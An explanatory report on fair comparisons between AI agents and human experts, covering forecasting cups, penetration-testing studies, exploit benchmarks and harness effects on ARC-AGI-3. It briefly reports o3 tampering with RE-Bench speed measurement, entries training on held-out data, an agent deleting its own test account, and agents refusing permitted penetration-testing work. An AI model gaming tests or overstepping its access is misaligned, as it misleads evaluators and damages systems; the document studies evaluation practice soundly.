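A season's 50 questions also give less information than 50 independent ones would, because their outcomes are related. For example, a war that closes a shipping route could decide several questions about oil, trade and diplomacy at once. If the scores on n questions have an average pairwise correlation of r, the questions give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 15. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving related questions lower weights, but it can't adjust for connections that nobody has noticed.

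One first place is therefore weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster, or even that it is better than the runner-up. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that small samples and many comparisons could explain why some bots outscored top forecasters in recent Cups. *Telling the Future* calls the Cup results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though its author works with one of the companies that did well.

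Repeated high finishes are much harder to explain by luck than a single one. Suppose the same 50 equally good forecasters compete every season. Each has a 10% chance of finishing in the top five in any one season, and a 0.1% chance of doing so three seasons in a row. Someone has to win each season, but there is only about a 5% chance that any of them would finish in the top five three times running.

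By this standard, Mantic's record is better evidence than Liang's single win. Its agent was in the top ten in summer 2025, fall 2025 and spring 2026, and again in the provisional standings for summer 2026. Most leading entrants were less consistent. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were still there midway through the summer season, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th.

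GreeneiBot2 has done well in different kinds of tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports that the bot came ninth among 2,975 participants, most of them human, in a 2025 contest. It then won the spring 2026 bot tournament and was the highest-ranked bot against the individual Pros.

Repeating a result doesn't rule out an advantage from coverage, because an agent that answers every question can do so every season. The next test, the fall Cup, is under way and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

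### Borrowing the crowd's forecast

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It is better than most of the forecasts that go into it, because individual errors partly cancel out. Its average peer score is 14.8, and it has ranked in the top ten on the site's main leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

An entrant with no forecasting skill could therefore do well by copying the Community Prediction. To prevent this, Metaculus hides it at the start of many tournament questions, but entrants can still copy it afterwards. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and the Community Prediction is hidden for the first three. Someone who copied it for the remaining 27 would earn about 13 points if it did as well as usual. Over 60 questions, that is about 800 points, far more than the 480 the agent earned in the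 earlier example. Copying would probably earn less in the Cup, where many rivals are stronger than the average Metaculus user and can see the same forecast.

Copying also suits software, since an agent can check every question each hour and follow any change. More skilled forecasters can also start from the crowd's forecast and move away from it only when they have good evidence. The Cup's rankings don't show how much any agent relied on the crowd.

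The Pros in the matched comparison could similarly learn from one another, but the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Each Pro's score may therefore partly reflect the skill of the other nine.

Metaculus can calculate a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast an entrant had in place when the crowd's forecast became visible. If the Cup ranked entrants by their average spot score on questions they had all answered, they would gain nothing from copying the crowd afterwards or updating more often.

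## Controlled comparisons: same targets, matched time, limited speed

Metaculus gave its bots and its Pros the same questions but different amounts of time to answer them. A December 2025 study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), came closer to matching both the task and the time. In the study, ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents searched one university's computer science network for flaws. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weaknesses.

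The network had about 8,000 machines. The agents worked from the same kind of virtual computer as the people. Each person had access for four days and could actively work for up to ten hours, for a flat fee of $2,000. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted in the comparison.

ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervisor assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran two versions, A1 and A2. A1 used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. A2 rotated the supervisor role among several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

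Being first earned nothing in this study. If five people reported the same flaw, all five got the points.

### The score and the ranking

Lin and colleagues added up points for each valid finding:

total score = sum over valid findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight was 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informational finding. Technical complexity combined a rating of how hard the flaw was to detect with a rating of how hard it was to exploit:

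- complexity = detection + exploitation, if the participant exploited the flaw
- complexity = detection − 0.2 × exploitation, if the participant only confirmed that it was there

Someone who exploited a critical flaw rated 2 for detection and 6 for exploitation therefore earned 16 points, while someone who only confirmed it earned 8.8. The people are labeled P1 to P10 in the table.

| Participant | Valid reports | Severity | Complexity | Total |
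|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| **ARTEMIS A2** | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 of 7 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| **ARTEMIS A1** | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| P8 | 4 of 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 5 of 6 | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 6 of 6 | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
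| **Codex, GPT-5** | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| P6 | 3 of 4 | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| **CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4** | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| **CyAgent, GPT-5** | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

A2 came second overall, second on severity and third on complexity. It would have come second or third under any weighting of the two measures.

The agent's exact place is less certain. The table gives P4 64 points for severity, but the paper's list of findings shows six critical flaws, two high, four medium and one low for P4, which add up to 72. Using 72 would raise P4's total to 93.8, only 1.4 points behind the agent, and weighting severity about 10% more heavily would then put P4 ahead.

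The exploitation rule matters more. P4 reported 13 valid flaws but seems to have exploited only a few. If the formula had given full credit for every valid flaw, exploited or not, P4 would have come first with 153 points, P1 second with 139 and A2 third with 112. Lin and colleagues wanted to reward technical skill over easy findings, which is sensible for a study of capability, but a company that just wants a list of flaws to fix might prefer P4.

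The formula also has no penalty for invalid reports. Two of A2's 11 reports were invalid, while all but two of the people submitted only valid ones. Deducting three points per invalid report would put A2 behind P2, and deducting five would also put it behind P4. A2 stays in the top four under all these rules, which is still a strong result against ten professionals.

### Equal hours, unequal effort

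ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once, and as many as eight. If that average held throughout, ten hours of running time gave it about 28 hours of agent work. People can run automated scans in the background, but they have to examine the results one at a time. One participant, P2, noticed a promising server early on but never went back to it, although other participants reported a flaw there. When ARTEMIS found a similar lead, it immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate.

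Some of ARTEMIS's score therefore came from parallel work. The agent usually left longer gaps between submissions than the people did, so its score didn't come from flooding the researchers with reports.

The other agents used little of their available time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. Two more agents refused the task and another got stuck at the start, so all three scored nothing. GPT-5 earned 53.2 points when run in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. Yet on Cybench's short, self-contained challenges, it did about equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). ARTEMIS seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model working on a long search.

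The human participants didn't have exactly equal time either. P1, who won, had done a good deal of research on the network before the official start.

The two versions of ARTEMIS also differed in price, with A1 costing about $18 an hour to run and A2 about $59. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with roughly $60 an hour for the average American penetration tester, based on salary. They don't count the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times in case they did damage. The people in the study also cost more than $60 an hour, at $2,000 for ten hours, or $200 an hour.

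Over ten hours, A1, which came seventh, cost about $30 per valid finding, while A2 cost about $66. A buyer could run three copies of A1 for the price of one A2. Whether three copies would find more depends on how often they would find the same flaws, which is unknown because Lin and colleagues scored only one run of each version. Single runs also make it hard to tell how much of the gap between A1 and A2 comes from the models, as the researchers believe, and how much from luck.

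### Could the agent have found what it missed?

After the main test, Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They had A1 search for each flaw with five levels of help, from a detailed hint to just the name of the machine. Each search lasted at most two hours.

According to the results table, A1 found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints and two with slight ones. It found none with general background information, and one when it knew only which machine to examine. But according to the paper's text, A1 found that last flaw, involving a remote-control page for Windows machines, only with medium and the most detailed hints. If the text is right, A1 found all four flaws with the most detailed hints, and none when given only background information or the machine to examine.

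Either way, A1 found each of the four flaws at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a flaw rather than exploiting it. This is plausible, but a hint from somebody who already knows the answer can supply much of the solution. A1 also had only one attempt at each combination of flaw and hint, so we can't tell whether it consistently misses a flaw under those conditions or missed it by chance.

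A1 was also less likely to find the intended flaw when it submitted more reports. It often reported something minor on the machine and moved on. More running time wouldn't necessarily change this.

Some gaps between people and agents had simpler causes. Eight of the ten people found the flaw in the remote-control page, which was easy to use with a mouse but awkward for an agent that worked through text commands. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that no person reported. The people gave up because modern browsers wouldn't load the server's page, but the agent didn't need a browser.

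### What ten people found

The ten professionals made 69 valid reports, which described 49 different flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. Everyone found at least one critical flaw, and the number of valid findings per person ranged from 3 to 13.

Because the findings were so scattered, the network probably contained many flaws that nobody reported. No one knows what share of the flaws any participant found, and another ten professionals might have produced a different list. "Better than nine out of ten professionals" therefore applies only to these ten people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

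Conditions were also easier than in a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about the study and allowed suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. A typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about who would lead after ten days.

The researchers built ARTEMIS, the agent that did best. An appendix describes a second version of its scaffold that they designed after studying P2's session. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited indirectly from a person's work on the same network. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI paid for the research.

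### How the time limit can pick the winner

METR, the research organisation whose method Petrov and Volkov borrowed, had already shown in 2024 how much the length of a test can matter. *RE-Bench* set seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster, and compared the best AI agents of the time with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

| Total time per task | Result |
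|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the people |
| 8 hours | The people were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The people scored about twice as high as the best agent |

A two-hour test would have shown agents far ahead of experts, and a 32-hour test would have shown the reverse.

The total time could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counting. Eight hours of agent time, for example, might be sixteen half-hour runs. The 32-hour result for people also came from several eight-hour attempts, not from one expert working for 32 hours.

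Dividing the time this way suited the agents of 2024, which made fast progress and then tended to get stuck. Starting over gave them another chance, though repeated attempts had the usual diminishing returns. An expert working for eight hours, by contrast, can still use in the last hour what they learned in the first seven.

The two-hour result probably overstates the agents' ability relative to the experts. It uses the experts' scores from a quarter of the way through an eight-hour attempt, when some were still getting to know the code. They might have worked differently with a two-hour deadline.

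The agents in *RE-Bench* used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so we can infer little about agents in 2026 from the point at which people overtook them. Newer models' scores are also harder to trust. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on these tasks, for example by interfering with how the test measured a program's speed. An agent that scores higher when given more time may therefore have found a way around the task.

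### Limits on speed in games

Game organisers had to deal with machine speed before language-model agents existed. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On the show, the first player to press a button after the host finishes reading a clue gets to answer, and a player who presses too early is locked out for a fraction of a second.

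Watson received the text of each clue electronically, along with a signal when the buttons became active. The producers made it press a real button like everyone else, which slowed it slightly, but it could still respond within about a hundredth of a second every time. Jennings wrote afterwards that this consistency was a big advantage. IBM pointed out that people can time their press to the end of the host's reading, whereas Watson had to wait for the signal.

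Suppose all three players in a Jeopardy! match know the same 80% of the answers. If one player always wins the race to the button, that player will answer all of those clues, and the score will make it look as if they know far more than the others. Watson clearly knew a lot, or it would have lost money on wrong answers. But nobody replayed the match with a delay on Watson's button, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from knowledge and how much from timing.

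DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the strategy game *StarCraft II* against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in December 2018, and beat each of them by five games to none. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. AlphaStar averaged around 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. However, it could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

Critics also objected to using the average action rate, because AlphaStar could act in very fast, precise bursts during battles, when speed matters most. People also make many needless clicks, so they get less control than AlphaStar from the same number of actions.

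DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019. This version had trained for only seven days, though in DeepMind's internal tests it was almost as strong as the version without a camera. The loss suggested that the camera mattered, but one game between an experienced professional and a program with so little training can't show how much the restriction weakened the program.

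Later that year, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described a version with a camera and a tighter limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of active players, so superhuman speed wasn't necessary to beat nearly everyone.

The new limits left some of the dispute unresolved. A single AlphaStar action could combine choosing units, giving an order and picking a target, which the game's counter might record as three actions. AlphaStar also made no misclicks from fatigue. Because DeepMind changed the training as well as the limits, comparing results before and after the changes doesn't isolate the effect of speed. To measure that effect, one finished program would have to play the same opponents at several speeds.

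### Two tools at the same price

*Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* (Carettoni and Trummer, 2026) compares two companies that sell AI security testing, XBOW and Aikido, on the same targets. Carettoni and Trummer, who work for the security consultancy Doyensec, picked two open-source web applications at random from a list of 442 and bought a $4,000 test of each one from each company. Doyensec's staff then checked every reported flaw by hand.

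| Application | Aikido, real flaws | XBOW, real flaws | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fider (collects user feedback) | 17 of 19 reported | 24 of 25 reported | 3 |
| Photoview (photo gallery) | 32 of 32 reported | 7 of 7 reported | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 31 | 7 |

Aikido found more flaws in total, but XBOW found more in Fider. If the random draw had picked two applications like Fider, the report might have named a different winner. Seven of XBOW's findings in Fider had the same underlying cause, and counting them as one would cut its lead there from 24–17 to 18–17, without any similar adjustment to Aikido's list.

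Few of either company's reports were false, but the low overlap suggests that each missed many flaws. The capture-recapture formula estimates about 136 flaws in Fider, which is probably too high if the tools have different strengths. Carettoni and Trummer also suspect that a closer look would reveal more matches, which would lower the estimate.

The tests cost the same but differed in time and conditions. Aikido finished each application in less than nine hours. XBOW took about two days on Photoview and six on Fider, where its agent deleted the account it was using and the server later stopped responding. XBOW's product could use only one account per test, which put it at a disadvantage in finding flaws that let one user see another's data. Doyensec couldn't see which models either company used or how much computing power they spent, so the test compares what a customer gets for $4,000, not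 how capable the agents are with equal resources.

Aikido paid for the study, helped set some of its constraints and had the right to publish Doyensec's work in full or only in part. Doyensec did the grading and says it never adjusted the results. Hacktron, a competitor of both companies, wrote that it trusted Doyensec to have run the test fairly.

Aikido, the sponsor, describes the results less carefully than the report does. It advertises "58% more coverage" and an overlap of three findings across both applications, but the report lists seven. It also says XBOW tested without source code, although Doyensec found that XBOW's setup accepted source code and that its guide recommended uploading it. Carettoni and Trummer called the differences "generally incremental rather than stark".

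In an earlier test, XBOW gave five hired penetration testers, from junior to principal level, 40 hours to solve as many of 104 new exercises as they could, and had its agent attempt the same set. The company announced that its agent matched a top human tester. XBOW built the agent, organised the comparison and reported the result itself.

### Scoring each step of an attack

The number of flaws an agent finds is weak evidence of what it can do with them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts from 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The agent receives the official fix for each bug, which reveals where the problem was, and tries to turn the bug into a working attack. ARTEMIS mostly had trouble spotting flaws, while *ExploitBench* tests whether an agent can exploit them.

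The benchmark has 16 steps in five tiers. They start with reaching the faulty code, then move through crashing the program and escaping the protected area V8 keeps around web-page data, and end with running the attacker's own code. Software checks each step using new random values each time, so an agent can't pass by copying an old answer.

Every model got three attempts at each bug, and a stage counted if any attempt reached it. For five of the nine models, the table shows the number of bugs on which the model reached each stage.

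| Model | Triggers the bug | Some control inside V8 | Escapes the protected area | Runs own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs to GPT-5.5's 27, so a benchmark that counted only triggered bugs would show a fairly modest lead. But Mythos Preview completed 18 attacks, while GPT-5.5 and Haiku completed none. A benchmark that counted only complete attacks would therefore put GPT-5.5 level with Haiku, even though the steps in between show that GPT-5.5 can do much that Haiku can't.

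Lee and Brumley limited each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by an action. They rejected a time limit because some companies' servers respond much more slowly than others, and a spending limit because prices differ widely. Models that reached a given tier needed similar numbers of turns, within a factor of about two, but their times varied more than tenfold.

However, the amount of work done in a turn varies. Some models write about three times as much per turn as others. The instructions also encourage the agent to take several independent actions in one turn, so a model that often does this gets more done within the limit.

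The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, run through OpenAI's Codex, cost about a twelfth as much as Mythos Preview, and suggested that OpenAI could close the gap by spending more on computing. Lee and Brumley doubt that budget was the main obstacle, because the other models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit and many attempts stalled well before it.

They also tried prompting models that were stuck or had stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it still never ran its own code. When it used Codex as its scaffold, it ran its own code on one bug. This is good evidence that a few hundred more turns wouldn't have been enough. It doesn't show what GPT-5.5 could do with twelve times as many fresh attempts, which would be the fair test of The Decoder's suggestion.

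Reports of Mythos Preview's score differ slightly because they count different numbers of attempts. Lee and Brumley report complete attacks on 18 bugs without the extra prompts and 16 with them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report 21 because they combine both sets of runs, counting a bug if any of six attempts succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* also gives 21 and mentions occasional "human hints", but the benchmark's software sent the prompts automatically.

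Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview. They write that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley for checking. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic paid for the use of its models but had no involvement in the measurements. The two statements can hardly both be true as written. This matters less with automatic grading than it would with human judges, but it still matters who chose the settings and ran the attempts.

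Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, which launched the benchmark alongside its own training environments for AI models and so gains from interest in the subject. He warned in Infosecurity Magazine against assuming the results would carry over to other targets, such as web applications.

A second benchmark supports his caution. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) covers 898 bugs in a wider range of software. Its main test gives agents two hours per bug and switches off some of the usual defences. Under those rules, Mythos Preview produced 157 working attacks and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Mythos Preview leads on both benchmarks, but the two models look fairly close on *ExploitGym* alone.

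## What a fair comparison requires

Some researchers count speed and the ability to run many copies at once as part of an AI agent's capability. Others want a test to remove the effect of both. An organiser has to choose a position before setting a time limit or deciding how many copies an entrant may run.

### Does scale count as capability?

Anthropic concedes that Claude's speed in one hacking contest came partly from running several copies in parallel, but adds that scaling up agents is "arguably easier than finding additional human cybersecurity experts". Lin and colleagues, who ran the ARTEMIS study, write that contests between people and agents miss the most important added risk, which is the speed and efficiency of many capable agents working at once.

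Their argument relies on the fact that anyone with enough money can run a hundred copies of an agent, which is impossible with the world's best human hacker. An attacker would use as many copies as they could afford, so a test limited to one copy measures a weaker system than the one defenders will face.

The opposing view is that a high total is weak evidence of how hard a problem an agent can solve. *AI Agents That Matter* supported this view in 2024 with results from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It compared published agents that used elaborate planning and reflection methods with simple strategies, such as asking a model up to five times until its program passed the example tests. The simple strategies were about as accurate, and one elaborate agent cost over 50 times as much as one simple strategy. Developers had credited their designs with gains that retrying could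 match. The paper calls retrying "scientifically meaningless" as a way to raise accuracy and argues that evaluations must control for cost.

Retrying doesn't help a researcher learn which design works better, but it does produce more working programs, which may be all a customer wants. The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different questions.

Two measures of the same runs can lead to different conclusions about whether progress is accelerating. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts chose machine-learning experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. One measure compares how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. By that measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Another measure, which compares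 only the final scores, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

A claim about what an agent can do at scale also needs a stated budget, because the same money could pay for people instead. At the rates in Lin and colleagues' study, $2,000 pays for ten hours of a professional's work or about 110 hours of running the cheaper version of ARTEMIS.

Each kind of reader needs a different measure:

| Question | Measure | What the measure leaves out |
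|---|---|---|
| How hard a problem can AI solve? | Solve rate at each level of difficulty, on a fixed budget | How much an agent could find if it ran on thousands of targets |
| What could an attacker do? | Exploitable flaws per dollar and per day, including those others reported first | Whether any of the flaws was hard to find |
| What will the agent find on my systems? | Valid findings per target, with false alarms and the price | How the agent performs on other people's systems |

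The measures can favour different agents. Suppose one agent finds a flaw in 25% of targets at $100 per target, and another finds a flaw in 5% of the same targets at $2 per target. With $3,000, the expensive agent searches 30 targets and finds seven or eight flaws, while the cheap one searches 1,500 and finds 75. An attacker who can choose among thousands of websites would prefer the cheap agent, but a company with only one website would probably prefer the expensive one. The exception would be if running the cheap agent fifty times on that website, also for $100, kept finding new flaws.

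### When the test hides the skill

A test can also make a competitor look less capable than it is. Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows (competence) from what it does in a particular situation (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so they probably understand that things fall but have poor control of their hands. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

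Removing a limitation can also confirm a difference in capability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He never learned its grammar, which is evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as DeepMind did when it made AlphaStar use a camera. They can give people the machine's limits, or they can choose different tasks that test the same ability. ARTEMIS missed the flaw in the remote-control page, which was awkward to use without a mouse. Giving the agent control of a browser, or making the people work through text commands, would help show whether the agent lacked the skill to find the flaw or only a suitable way to use the page.

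Firestone was mainly asking whether machines recognise images the way people do, and his rules don't settle who should win a contest. A buyer has little reason to care why an agent missed a flaw, but the reason matters to someone estimating capability, because it may be a missing tool that a developer can often add within weeks.

### Name the competitor

An entry should identify the model, scaffold and settings, and the person, team or company behind them. Otherwise readers may credit a model with what its scaffold did, or compare a company with an individual. They may also assume that a "human" team worked without AI, although many top teams now use agents.

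Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a model's score. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games whose players must work out the rules and goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The table shows the score and total cost at three of the six reasoning settings.

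| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, but with effort set to "none" for both, the Provider Adapter runs still scored far higher than the best Standard run.

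In July, OpenAI argued for testing models with the settings its products use, which also gives its own models higher scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages from long games. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way.

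Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had repeated. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better in the same harness, but about 37 points of the apparent 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

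### Match the budget, or report it

Organisers should match entrants' time, attempts, parallel copies and money, or report them, so that readers don't mistake scale or speed for skill. They can rarely match all four. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model and expert up to 40 hours on one processor within 120 hours of clock time. Everyone used the same coding agent, so programming skill couldn't decide the result.

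Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts, so if the researchers had matched spending instead of computing time, they could have run the model about 30 times and kept the best result. Matching computing time suits their purpose of measuring how well a competitor chooses experiments, but a buyer would learn more from matching cost.

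Organisers should also record how much of the budget each competitor used, since some agents stop early. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks and found that extra time improved results only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model.

### Give both sides the same access and tools

Unequal conditions can distort a result in either direction. In one of Claude's network-defence contests, the human teams had to protect physical devices such as security cameras, but Claude did not. In the earlier qualifier, the attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the human teams. But Anthropic's researchers had mistakenly given Claude an outdated version of a tool, which held it back.

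Equal access should usually include AI tools for the human competitors, because nearly all professional hackers now use them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, let its human participants use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and the benchmark's agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. This doesn't show that people were better overall, because if all three were equally good, the better person would still beat the agent about two-thirds of the time.

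Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so their study compares models with unaided human judgement. But *AppSci-Bench* is closer to ordinary professional work. A larger trial could include people working with AI, people working without it, and an agent working alone.

### Record help, duplicates and failures

Without a log of human help, an agent gets credit for its operators' work. The log should show who chose the targets, what people told the agent during the run, and which findings they removed before submission. If an agent produces 100 findings, 60 of them real, and the company's staff discard 35 of the 40 false ones, 92% of the 65 submitted reports will be valid, compared with 60% of the agent's original findings.

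Lin and colleagues had their human participants' computers save screen recordings and log commands every two seconds, and asked the participants to note why they were pursuing each target. Agents' operators could keep the same kind of record.

When organisers measure skill, they should count a valid finding as a success even if another competitor reported it first, since otherwise a slow competitor looks unskilled. They should also list every target on which a competitor found nothing, because a find rate that leaves out those targets is meaningless.

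How a comparison should score refusals depends on what it is meant to measure. When Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused one of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. Lin and colleagues gave agents that refused a score of zero. A buyer should prefer the zero, because an agent that refuses to work finds nothing. Treating a refusal as missing makes more sense for someone measuring what a model can do.

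### Grade blind, on fresh targets

Graders should not know whether a report came from a person or an agent, because judging a flaw leaves room for bias. In Lin and colleagues' list of findings, the professionals' own severity ratings differ from the final ones for 26 of 69 valid reports. Language models' recognisable writing style makes the source hard to hide, but requiring evidence in a standard form would help.

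Graders also need a written rule for what counts as a separate flaw. One version of ARTEMIS earned credit twice for default logins on two models of the same Dell device. Counting these as one flaw would cut its total from 53.2 points to 39.2 and move it from seventh place to ninth, if nobody else's score changed.

New tasks prevent an agent from succeeding by remembering a published solution. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason. They also use an AI auditor to check the record of every run for cheating, and they confirm each accusation by hand. The auditor found no cheating in the official entries of the current leading models. Among the entries it found invalid, the most common offence was training on data reserved for checking results.

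### Publish every entry

Publishing only the best run makes luck look like skill. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same setup rather than between different setups. So if a setup scores ten points above average in one run, we should expect it to score only about five points above average in the next.

Organisers should also fix their scoring rules in advance, so that nobody can choose a rule to suit the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, recommends publishing an analysis plan before the run. It also recommends a pilot, calibrated baselines, and checks for leaked answers and ways to game the test.

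### Describe the people

"Human level" can refer to very different people. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both figures can be true because the first is about what people can solve at all, while the second is an average score that also depends on how many moves the testers made.

ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and measured how many moves they needed on each level. Its human baseline was the median among those who finished, which is a demanding standard on hard levels. If 40% of players finish a level, the median finisher does better than about 80% of everyone who tried. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, though only with the Provider Adapter.

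*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers who report human baselines to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources people had and any differences between their test and the AI's. If developers summarise the two sets of results differently, such as by comparing the best human score with the model's average, they should explain why.

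*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and machines should attempt exactly the same items, and that the people should be new to the task. The second condition matters in expert contests too, because a participant who has already studied the targets makes people look faster than they are. The winner in Lin and colleagues' study had done so.

Companies have been slow to report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

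### A bug-hunting trial

A trial that met these requirements could test whether an agent finds flaws in more web applications than professional testers do. It might work like this:

1. Researchers list all the applications whose owners agree to take part and draw a random sample.
2. They make identical copies of each application and give one to the agent and one to a professional, with the same accounts, documents and access to tools.
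3. Each side searches for up to ten hours, and the agent runs as a single copy. Reports stay sealed, so neither side can see the other's, and an earlier report never blocks a later one.
4. Software records when each side finds a flaw, when a person approves the report, and when it arrives.
5. Reviewers who don't know the source try to reproduce each flaw and apply the rule for merging duplicates.
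6. The researchers publish the results for every target, including those where nobody found anything.

The main measure would be the share of applications in which each side found at least one valid flaw of medium severity or higher. The researchers could measure difficulty by having a separate group of professionals search the same applications. A flaw that few of them found would count as hard, regardless of which side found it in the main trial.

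The copies also solve a safety problem. If researchers kept a serious flaw in a live website secret for several days, a criminal might find it. With copies, they can warn the owner at once without changing what the competitors see. But a copy has no real users and nobody defending it, so the results might not carry over to a live attack.

Once the reports are in, the researchers can use the times to rescore the trial as a race. They can credit only the first report, give half credit to the second, or subtract the delay for human review, and see how the ranking changes. This could test FireCompass's claim that its agent was skilled but slow.

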